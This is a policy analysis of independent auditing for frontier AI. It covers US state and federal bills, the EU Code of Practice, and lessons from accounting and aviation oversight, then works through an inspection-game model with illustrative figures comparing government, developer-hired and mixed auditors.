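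Frontier AI has so few competent auditors that losing one would disrupt oversight, and some plans would keep the number small. Connecticut's new pilot programme allows at most five IVOs, according to AI Frontiers. Regulators therefore need punishments they would be willing to use, such as fines, a ban on taking new clients or the disqualification of individual staff. A government with its own testers could also make a more credible threat to remove an IVO, because the testers could do its work while its clients looked for another.

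### What the laws and bills require

California's SB 813 changed a great deal before it became law. Under an earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Only this legal shield failed, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the rest of the bill on 9 September 2026. AI Frontiers incorrectly describes the whole bill as having failed this session.

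The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating IVOs and states that no developer has to use one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls that phrase unclear but suggests courts may count an audit in the developer's favour.

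IVOs can charge the developer market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an IVO may still have an incentive to please the developer so that it gets hired again. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking into account matters such as conflicts of interest, false statements in its reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

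Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a state register will be able, from 2029, to sell a "covered AI audit". Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon apparently wouldn't count unless a state law required it, so much of METR's and Apollo's work may fall outside both laws' definition of a covered audit.

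AB 1405 has fairly detailed rules on auditor independence. Auditors can't check their own earlier work or negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for its subject at that company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months after the audit before taking a job with the company, but the signed law lets them start as soon as they stop working on the audit.

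The auditor has to list in its report any material gaps in the evidence and access it received, which should make it harder to pass off a shallow audit as a deep one. But it gives the report to the audited company, and neither the state nor the public automatically sees it.

Even light supervision costs money. In 2025, the agency put the cost of an earlier version of the register at \$5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That is at least half of CAISI's budget. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, arguing that California would create its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

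After the summer's AI break-ins, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. It must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

Illinois, unlike California, has made audits compulsory through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. MINT reports that from 2028, frontier developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue will have to commission an independent audit of their compliance every year and publish a summary. Annual audits would miss most new models.

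A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. AI Frontiers reports that the bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with enough access, information and time. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. Because evaluators are scarce, the second exception could apply often.

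| Law or bill | Who is covered | Who selects | Who pays | Independence rules | Who receives the report | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with revenue above \$500 million | Developer | Developer | Auditor must be an independent third party | Developer; the public gets a summary | None reported for auditors |
| California SB 813 (law) | Nobody has to use an IVO | Developer | Developer, at market rates | Fee can't depend on the result; no operational or management dependence | No rule for individual audits; the state gets an annual report on the IVO's methods | Suspension or loss of IVO status |
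| California AB 1405 (law; registration compulsory from 2029) | Auditors who check compliance with state AI law | Audited company | Audited company | No conflicting interests, auditing of own work or job talks during the audit | Audited company | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Largest frontier developers | Developer, typically | Developer, typically | Auditor needs a licence | Federal overseers | IVO depends on its licence |
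| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Developer | Left to the developer and evaluator | No financial, operational or management dependence | EU AI Office, with the developer's own report | None for evaluators; the developer risks fines under the AI Act |

In every row of the table, the company being audited normally picks its auditor. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. California may be the first to change how auditors are chosen. In November, advisers appointed by Governor Newsom recommended that the state license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and consider assigning them to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

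The same recommendations would make audits compulsory and have IVOs give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Hadfield was one of the four advisers, so the panel's willingness to consider taking the choice of verifier away from developers is notable. The plan isn't binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign them.

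The panel recommends funding a public computing programme with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. This could backfire, because a developer could reduce what it owes by buying a cheaper audit. A levy on revenue or computing power would avoid this problem.

### Lessons from nine other industries

None of these laws reserves any tests for government employees. Stein and colleagues think some tests should be reserved for them, based on a comparison of auditing in nine industries. Eight of the cases are American: civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, the risks of financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the EU's audits of large online platforms.

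They split each audit into three stages (designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence) and recorded how far public bodies took part in each. They then ranked the industries on features that might explain the differences. For example, they used the length of an industry's international standards and the share still under development to measure how uncertain its risks were, and a national register of risks to measure harm to outsiders.

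Public bodies tended to do more when outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, and checking a company's claims was expensive. They also did more in industries dominated by a few companies. In aviation, the public body is heavily involved in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only supervises the auditors.

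Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a rule with three steps:

1. Ask how critical the audit is, judged by the potential harm, the uncertainty, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of checking. The more critical it is, the more independent the auditor should be.
2. If the audit is less critical, ask who has or could most easily build the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently.
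3. Choose the auditor for each stage accordingly.

For frontier AI, this reasoning leads them to propose a direct role for public bodies in sensitive grey-box and white-box tests. Private firms under public supervision could do most black-box tests and audits of governance and security. They suggest paying for the system with both public money and industry fees.

Nine cases give only weak support for this rule. At least five factors often occur together, so there is no way to tell which of them matter. Nuclear power, for example, is dangerous, secretive and concentrated. Some of the measures are also crude, since a long technical standard could mean that people understand the risks well.

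The larger gap is between how governments audit and how they should. Stein and colleagues assumed that an arrangement works well if it suits its industry's conditions, and didn't measure results. If governments have been making the same mistake in several industries, their rule would repeat it. The case for public testers rests more on the fact that they have access to secret threat information and don't depend on clients than on the comparison with other industries.

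Technology may also weaken the argument from sensitive information. In summer 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose contents the hardware keeps encrypted. MINT reports that Google never saw the test questions and AVERI never saw the model's weights. If this works for the most dangerous subjects, a public body could let private firms use secret tests without revealing them to developers.

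The pilot fell well short of that. It used a small model on a single chip, AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and Google's own services verified the enclave. The setup also protects black-box tests, whereas Stein and colleagues worry most about white-box ones.

### Inspecting the auditors

Someone has to check auditors' work, whoever selects them. The longest-running example of such oversight is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees American financial auditors. Congress created it in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Before that, accounting firms mostly reviewed one another.

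The SEC supervises the PCAOB, and listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee. Audited companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but they can't choose the inspectors. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms with listed clients at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick a sample of a firm's audits, mostly ones they expect to be difficult, and read the working papers to see whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion.

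According to the board's reports, the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency of this kind rose from 34% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. For the four biggest firms, it was 20% in 2024. These figures show that even a profession with a century of practice can issue many clean reports without enough work to support them. They don't mean that 39% of company accounts were wrong, because inspectors tend to pick audits where problems are more likely, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct.

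The board can fine firms, order changes and bar firms or individuals from auditing listed companies. Its largest fine up to 2024 was \$25 million, against KPMG's Dutch firm, whose staff had shared answers in training exams. A global accounting firm can afford a fine of that size, but it would ruin a small AI evaluator.

Inspections seem to improve audits. The best evidence comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries refused to let the board's inspectors in, so Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, could compare auditors who could face an inspection with those who couldn't. Those who could were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to companies'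 earnings news once the inspection regime was in place, which suggests they trusted the numbers more.

The published reports may do less good than the inspections. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found no sign that companies used the reports to tell good audit firms from bad ones. The board doesn't name the clients whose audits it criticises, and it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. A similar board for AI audits could reasonably publish more.

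Inspectors can also be compromised. Around 2015–2017, KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and used the lists to recheck those audits. KPMG paid the SEC \$50 million in 2019. An AI oversight board would face this risk from the start, because it would recruit from the same few hundred people as the auditors and developers.

An AI board would also have fewer audits to learn from, perhaps a few dozen a year, each of a different kind, while the PCAOB can compare hundreds. It could still read the auditor's transcripts, repeat some of the tests and plant dangers to see whether the auditor finds them. This could be expensive. The PCAOB's budget was about \$400 million in 2025, five times AISI's, although it covers thousands of listed companies. Such a board would also be vulnerable to politics. In 2025, the House of Representatives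 passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision.

### Boeing's employees as the government's inspectors

American aircraft certification shows the risk of a public body delegating too much. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new aircraft design but has never had enough engineers to check all the details, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. Until 2009, the FAA itself appointed these employees at Boeing. After that, Boeing selected and managed them under a general authorisation from the FAA. Just over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in the programme.

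In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, late in the design process, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't find out about the change until after the first crash.

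In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a committee of the House of Representatives, found that Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about this and didn't tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees with such authority who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

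These employees were less independent than METR or any licensed IVO would be, since Boeing set their pay and promotions, so the case is stronger evidence about the public regulator than about private auditors. The FAA had all the legal power it needed, including the power to take back the delegated work, but it couldn't have done all that work itself. It took back one task, the final approval of each new 737 MAX, only in late 2019, after both crashes. By Stein and colleagues' measure, aviation has heavy public involvement, so the measure can fail to show when an agency that is formally in charge depends on the company for what it knows.

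Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it, and it is illegal for a manufacturer to interfere with their work. Manufacturers also have to tell the FAA directly about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. A similar duty would matter at least as much for frontier AI, because a developer can change a model's capabilities by giving it a new tool the day after the auditor signs the report.

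## Which arrangement leaves society better off

Public auditors have more reason to care about the harm a model could do, but private auditors may be better at finding the danger. Which advantage matters more depends on the penalty for lying, so a fair comparison has to vary the auditor's incentives, the auditor's skill and the penalty.

Nobody seems to have published a model that compares public, private and mixed auditors of AI when only the developer knows what its system can do. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) called the best role for public bodies under-explored, and later models mostly answer narrower questions. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) has a single auditor, who checks whether a company has removed people's data from a model. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate a market for AI evaluation, with language models playing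 developers, funders and regulators. They study whether test-makers should keep their tests secret, and list the effect of evaluators' independence among the hard open questions.

### A market of auditors against a government regulator

*Both Eyes Open*, by Bova and colleagues, comes closest to answering this question. It compares a market of private auditors, paid through vigilant incentives, with a government that regulates AI companies directly. In the model, the information hidden from auditors and the government is how carefully a company works, not what its AI can do. Good auditors and the government each catch 60% of unsafe companies and slow those they catch to half the speed of a safe company.

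Government auditing reduces risk more than private auditing. Some private auditors keep returning to cheap, useless audits, and companies then start cutting corners again, but the government never lowers its standards. It deters all unsafe behaviour in what Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where companies gain from cutting corners and society would rather they didn't. Outside that zone, however, the government also slows companies down when society would gain from letting them take the risk. Private auditors do this much less, because good auditing isn't profitable there and most of them stop doing it. Bova and colleagues count this failure as an advantage when nobody knows how dangerous AI is.

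Bova and colleagues' conclusion depends on who suffers in a disaster. In their basic version, only the company that skipped safety work does. For illustration, they suppose that language models like GPT-4 carry around a 50% risk of disaster and that skipping safety work makes development four times as fast. They conclude that auditing would mostly hold back work that society wants. Few people would accept that risk if the disaster could harm them. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to outsiders, auditing does much more good and over-regulation is largely no longer a concern. The private market then loses most of its advantage over the government.

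The comparison also assumes that the government is as skilled as the best private auditors, which is disputed. The numerical example below lets auditors differ in both skill and motive. Its figures are invented, so it can show what the answer depends on but not which arrangement is best in reality.

### An auditor that can stop auditing

In the audit model so far, the auditor is assumed to keep auditing at the rate it announced. Das and colleagues make the same assumption, since their auditor commits to a policy before anyone makes a claim. But if audits deter every developer from lying, the auditor never finds anything. Audits still take money and effort, so a self-interested auditor would cut back. Developers would then start lying again, which would give the auditor a reason to audit more.

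Economists call this an inspection game. An "audit" in this game means a serious search, so an auditor that makes only a cursory check counts as not auditing. A law that requires an annual audit, like the one in Illinois, doesn't solve the problem because it can't easily make the auditor search seriously.

Take the auditor first. An audit costs c. If a share μ of the models that developers call safe are really dangerous, an audit catches one with probability μ × d. Each catch is worth R, the auditor's stake, which could be a bonus, an avoided scandal or simply how much the auditor cares. Auditing is worthwhile if μ × d × R is at least c, so the suspected share of false reports has to reach

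$$\mu = \frac{c}{dR}$$

The share of false reports settles at μ, where the auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing. If developers lied more often, the auditor would examine every report, which would deter lying if the audits were good enough. If developers lied less often, the auditor would stop auditing, and they could lie freely.

The next step is to find m, the share of dangerous models that developers report as safe. Out of all models, a fraction q × m are dangerous but reported as safe, and 1 − q really are safe. False reports as a share of all reports of safety are therefore qm/(qm + 1 − q). Setting this equal to μ and solving for m gives

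$$m = \frac{\mu(1-q)}{q(1-\mu)}$$

If the answer is above 1, dangerous models are too rare for auditing to be worthwhile even when every developer lies, so the auditor never audits.

For some developers to lie and others not to, lying and honesty must cost them the same. As in the formula for the lowest sufficient audit rate, this happens when the chance of being caught is

$$a\,d = \frac{s}{F+s}$$

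A dangerous model does harm only if its developer lies and the auditor doesn't catch the lie. The expected harm per model is therefore

$$q\,m\,(1-a\,d)\,H$$

### Three auditors compared

Suppose one model in five is dangerous, safeguards cost \$200 million, and a dangerous model without them does \$5 billion of harm. Suppose also that a serious audit costs \$5 million, roughly what a year of the deeper audits in Brundage and colleagues' scheme might. Without audits, every developer with a dangerous model would lie about it, and the expected harm would be \$1 billion per model.

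The government-run auditor cares about harm as much as society does, so its stake is the full \$5 billion, but it detects only half of dangerous models. The developer-hired auditor detects 85% of them and has a stake of \$50 million. In the mixed arrangement, private auditors also detect 85%, and public oversight raises their stake to \$500 million. The difference in detection rates is based on the argument that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency and that competition disciplines them. AI Frontiers summarises this argument before criticising the current bills.

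With a hired auditor and a penalty of \$800 million, auditing a false report is worth 85% of \$50 million to the auditor, or \$42.5 million, so it spends \$5 million on an audit only if at least 11.8% of reports are false. False reports reach that share once developers lie about 53% of dangerous models. A 20% chance of being caught is enough to keep the other developers honest, so four lies in five succeed. Expected harm is 0.2 × 0.53 × 0.8 × \$5 billion, or about \$427 million per model.

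| Auditor | Share of false reports needed before it audits | Expected harm per model, \$800 million penalty | Expected harm per model, \$50 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-run | 0.2% | \$6 million | \$500 million |
| Developer-hired | 11.8% | \$427 million | \$107 million |
| Mixed | 1.2% | \$38 million | \$10 million |

The government is the best auditor with the large penalty and the worst with the small one. A developer that risks only \$50 million will lie unless it has at least an 80% chance of being caught. The government can't raise that chance above 50% even if it audits every model, so every developer with a dangerous model lies and half of them aren't caught. The other two auditors can reach 80% by examining 94% of reports.

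The switch happens at a penalty of \$200 million, the smallest that can deter lying when audits detect half of dangerous models. The auditor's motive matters most above that level, and its skill matters most below it. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with \$20 billion in turnover is well above \$200 million, while fines under American state laws are far below it. If the fine were all developers had to lose, the same agency could therefore be the best of the three auditors under EU law and the worst under California law.

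With California's \$1 million fine, none of the three arrangements can deter developers. The hired and mixed auditors would then examine every model and miss 15% of the dangerous ones. Expected harm would be \$150 million with either of them, compared with \$500 million with the government auditor.

### Why a smaller fine can mean less harm

For the hired and mixed auditors, cutting the penalty from \$800 million to \$50 million reduces harm by three-quarters, because the auditor catches more lies. The equation for m doesn't contain the penalty, F, so the cut doesn't change how often developers lie. That depends on what keeps the auditor working, which is its costs, skill and stake. The penalty only affects how often the auditor has to audit. It examines 24% of reports and catches 20% of lies with the large penalty, but has to examine 94% and catches 80% with the small one.

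Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same effect for two AI systems in training, one that solves problems and one that checks the answers. They note that researchers who study inspection games already call it the "paradox of penalties". They also cite laboratory experiments in which higher punishment led to fewer inspections, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to penalties more than it predicts. A large fine would therefore probably reduce lying directly, and the paradox would be weaker in practice than in the table.

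Agarwal and colleagues add that players who learn gradually don't generally settle at this equilibrium. Developers and auditors might instead go through cycles in which auditors grow complacent during quiet years until someone takes advantage.

The paradox is a poor reason to cut fines. Fines below about \$35 million can't deter lying, even when audits detect 85% of dangerous models. The paradox also disappears if a regulator can keep the auditor working when every developer is honest. Developers then have no reason to lie, and a larger fine means less has to be spent on audits.

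One way to do this is to test the auditor. Agarwal and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Rahman that deliberately creating occasional violations can keep a monitor honest. In the example, the mixed auditor would keep working if a regulator planted a danger in about one of every 85 models it might examine, provided the auditor had as much to lose by missing a planted danger as a real one. The hired auditor has a tenth as much at stake, so the regulator would have to plant a danger in more than one model in nine.

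### The stake matters more than the employer

A government auditor that detected 85% of dangerous models would do better than both of the others with either fine. Expected harm would be about \$4 million with the large fine and \$1 million with the small one. On these figures, a government that could hire enough skilled people would have no reason to use another auditor.

The more doubtful assumption is the \$5 billion stake, because no official loses \$5 billion when a model does harm. Burnat and Davidson similarly treat the auditor as a planner who cares about society's welfare, and say that how actual regulators behave is a separate question. An agency worried mainly about its next budget might have a stake closer to \$50 million. It would behave exactly like the hired auditor if it had 85% detection, but would do worse with 50%, because it would barely be willing to audit even if every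 developer with a dangerous model lied. Expected harm would then be at least \$800 million with the large fine. An agency with 50% detection needs a stake of \$85 million to match the hired auditor at that fine, and \$850 million to match the mixed one.

Assuming that the mixed auditor has \$500 million at stake is also optimistic, since an evaluator the size of METR doesn't have that much to lose. If the government never revokes a licence and its inspectors never repeat a test, the stake stays at \$50 million. The mixed arrangement then adds paperwork without reducing expected harm below the hired auditor's \$427 million. Raising the stake to even \$100 million would reduce expected harm to \$200 million.

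Brundage and colleagues warn that private audits without public oversight could turn into compliance theatre. In the example, public oversight prevents \$389 million of expected harm per model if it raises the stake tenfold and the large fine applies, but none if it leaves the stake unchanged.

Public money could also achieve the same result by reducing the auditor's costs. The equation for μ contains only the ratio of c to R, so cutting the auditor's costs by 90% has the same effect as multiplying its stake by ten. If a public body covered \$4.5 million of each \$5 million audit, the hired auditor would behave like the mixed one. But the money has to depend on the work. In the model by Bova and colleagues, a flat payment would not affect auditors' quality, because careless auditors receive it too. Computing power, secret test questions and expert staff would be better than cash, since they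 are useful mainly to an auditor that intends to do the work.

### Counting the other costs

Auditing can reduce harm and still cost society more than it saves. In the example, audits cost between \$1 million and \$5 million per model. Safeguards cost at most \$40 million per model on average, since only one model in five needs them. Taxes fund government audits and discourage some work and investment, so the totals below add 30% to the cost of those audits. The totals leave out the penalty because it only moves money from the developer to the state.

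| Auditor and penalty | Harm | Audits | Safeguards | Total cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-run, \$800 million | \$6 million | \$2 million | \$40 million | \$48 million |
| Developer-hired, \$800 million | \$427 million | \$1 million | \$23 million | \$451 million |
| Mixed, \$800 million | \$38 million | \$1 million | \$38 million | \$78 million |
| Government-run, \$50 million | \$500 million | \$7 million | \$20 million | \$527 million |
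| Developer-hired, \$50 million | \$107 million | \$4 million | \$36 million | \$147 million |
| Mixed, \$50 million | \$10 million | \$4 million | \$40 million | \$53 million |

Some rows don't add up exactly to their totals because of rounding. The ranking is the same as before at both fine levels. False alarms at the rate used earlier would add \$2–8 million per model, which wouldn't change the ranking.

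The ranking would change if dangerous models did less harm. With the large fine, the mixed auditor leaves society as well off as the government does once the harm, H, falls from \$5 billion to about \$1 billion. The hired auditor does so only when H falls to about \$220 million, where safeguards are barely worth their \$200 million cost.

Slow government audits could also change the ranking. Suppose each government audit delays the release, while private auditors work alongside the developer without delaying it. With the large fine, the government examines 40% of safe models, so it would lose its advantage over the mixed auditor if each delay cost about \$90 million. This could easily happen, because \$90 million is less than half the \$200 million cost of holding back a safe model in the earlier example. The hired auditor would beat the government only if each delay cost almost \$1.3 billion.

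### Testing, liability and subsidies

Governments could rely on liability instead, by making developers pay for any harm after it happens. In theory, a developer that expects to pay for the damage will take the right precautions without an auditor. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this fails when developers are more optimistic than everyone else.

For example, suppose a developer must pay for all the damage its model does. Society thinks the model has a 10% chance of doing \$5 billion of harm, but the developer privately thinks the chance is 1%. Society therefore expects \$500 million of damage, while the developer expects to pay only \$50 million. If the release is worth \$200 million, the developer will go ahead with a model that society would rather it withheld. A \$500 million tax before release would prevent this. However, Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes based on expected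 harm can lead developers to experiment too much in the short run, perhaps because optimists expect the trial to prove them right.

Their alternative, a possible trial before full release, avoids this because the regulator makes both decisions, including how many people take part in the trial. Their definition of a trial includes hiring experts to attack the system, so a pre-release audit could serve as its first stage.

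But their model leaves out developers that hide bad results from the trial, a problem an auditor would still have to solve. It also assumes that a smaller trial does proportionally less harm. That assumption fits political polarisation better than weapons, because a single terrorist among 1,000 trial users could cause a disaster.

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) combines liability with a period before attackers have access. The two work well together because liability gives people stronger incentives to prepare during that period. If the period is long enough, full liability is best in the paper's main case. When delaying wider access has serious drawbacks, a shorter period with partial liability can be better. Such a period could also give auditors some of the time they usually lack.

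Subsidies are another alternative to fines. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The businesses lose money when the model misbehaves, and both they and the provider can pay for more safety training. The provider benefits from its own safety work only through the fees it negotiates with the businesses, so it may do too little. Suppose \$6 million of work would save ten businesses \$1 million each. The work is worth doing, but a provider that recovers half of the savings would get only \$5 million, so it doesn't do the work.

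An audit that enforces a minimum standard could make the provider do the safety work. The businesses may then spend less on safety, but total safety doesn't fall. In Tsoy's analysis, fines and audits need no extra public funds, but they reduce profits, which may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies increase safety and profits, but taxpayers have to fund them. Tsoy suggests recovering part of the money through taxes on the companies.

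*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds, in its model, that a weak standard can lead the maker of a general-purpose model to do the legal minimum when it would have done more without any rule. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler cost assumptions and lack of competition between the businesses. Nobody has measured which assumptions are closer to the market for frontier models, so a legislature can't assume that a weak audit standard is harmless.

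Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the paper doesn't show whether subsidies would help when audits are unreliable. In the inspection game, subsidies could help. If the public paid three-quarters of the cost of safeguards, an honest developer would pay \$50 million instead of \$200 million. A 50% chance of being caught would then be enough to deter lying even with the \$50 million fine, so the government auditor could deter it by examining every model. Expected harm would fall from \$500 million to about \$4 million per model. Taxpayers would pay an average of \$30 million per model in subsidies, much of it to very rich companies.

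### Who gains and who loses

In the inspection game, developers as a group pay the same under any auditor that can deter them. A developer with a dangerous model expects to lose \$200 million whether it lies or not, which averages \$40 million across all models. Under the hired auditor with the large fine, about \$17 million of that \$40 million goes on fines instead of safeguards. Switching from this auditor to the mixed one would therefore cost developers nothing extra on average, and everyone else would avoid \$389 million of expected harm per model.

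Real developers differ more than this. Those with unusually expensive safeguards gain the most from weak auditing, so they have the most reason to lobby for it. Developers with safe models are harmed by false alarms and lose sales if buyers can't tell their models from dangerous ones, so they might welcome an audit that customers trust.

Users lose when safeguards make a model less helpful or an audit delays its release. Safeguards and audits also protect users from some harm, but they protect people who never use the model too. These outsiders gain the most from strict audits but have no say in the contract between the developer and the auditor, which is another reason to expect its terms to be too weak.

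If the government audits 25 models a year, the audits in the example cost taxpayers about \$40 million a year with the large fine and \$125 million with the small one. The \$40 million is four times CAISI's budget and about half of AISI's, but it is small compared with the cost of even one disaster that the government ends up paying for.

Among developers, smaller entrants could lose the most. A \$5 million audit takes a tenth of the revenue of a company earning \$50 million a year, but only 0.025% for one earning \$20 billion. Fines are also limited by what a company owns. If a company with \$250 million has to spend \$200 million on safeguards, it can pay a fine of at most \$50 million, whatever the law says. An auditor with an 85% detection rate would therefore have to examine 94% of its reports of safety, compared with 24% for a large rival facing an \$800 million fine, so the small company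 would face about four times as many audits per model.

A levy on revenue would shift most of the cost to large developers. A legislature could also exempt small ones, as Illinois does below \$500 million in revenue. But a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is, so an exemption protects competition at some risk to everyone else.

### What the model leaves out

Developers race each other, but the inspection game covers only one developer at a time. If a delay lets a rival take the market, being honest could cost a developer \$300 million instead of \$200 million. With the \$50 million fine, it would then lie unless its chance of being caught was at least 86%, slightly higher than the hired and mixed auditors can achieve. Neither would deter lying, and the government already doesn't at that fine. The model by Bova and colleagues does include a race, and in it rewarding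 auditors does less good with about ten AI companies than with 50, while the frontier has fewer than ten.

Audits can also leak secrets. Suppose each audit had a 1% chance of leaking something that did \$5 billion of harm, such as the weights of a dangerous model. That would add \$50 million to the expected cost of every audit, ten times the cost of the work. For the mixed auditor, this risk would cancel the benefit of the smaller fine, because the extra audits would cause as much harm through leaks as they prevented.

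*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes reducing this risk with a secure enclave, like the one AVERI used to test Google's model. Outsiders can then verify the published results, and users can later check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. Like AVERI's pilot, this design suits fixed tests better than white-box audits.

Finally, some harm can't be given a price. In the example, the government's expected harm stays near \$6 million however large H becomes, because its stake grows with H. But no real agency would keep becoming more careful without limit, and a sum of money means little if the harm is human extinction.

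For harm of that kind, it makes more sense to count how many dangerous models are released. With 25 models a year and the large fine, about two a year would get past the hired auditor, one every five years past the mixed auditor, and one every 31 years past the government. If even the last figure is too high, the alternative is to require safeguards on every model, whatever its developer reports. In the example, this would cost \$5 billion a year, including \$4 billion for models that were safe anyway. Auditors would still have to check that the safeguards worked.
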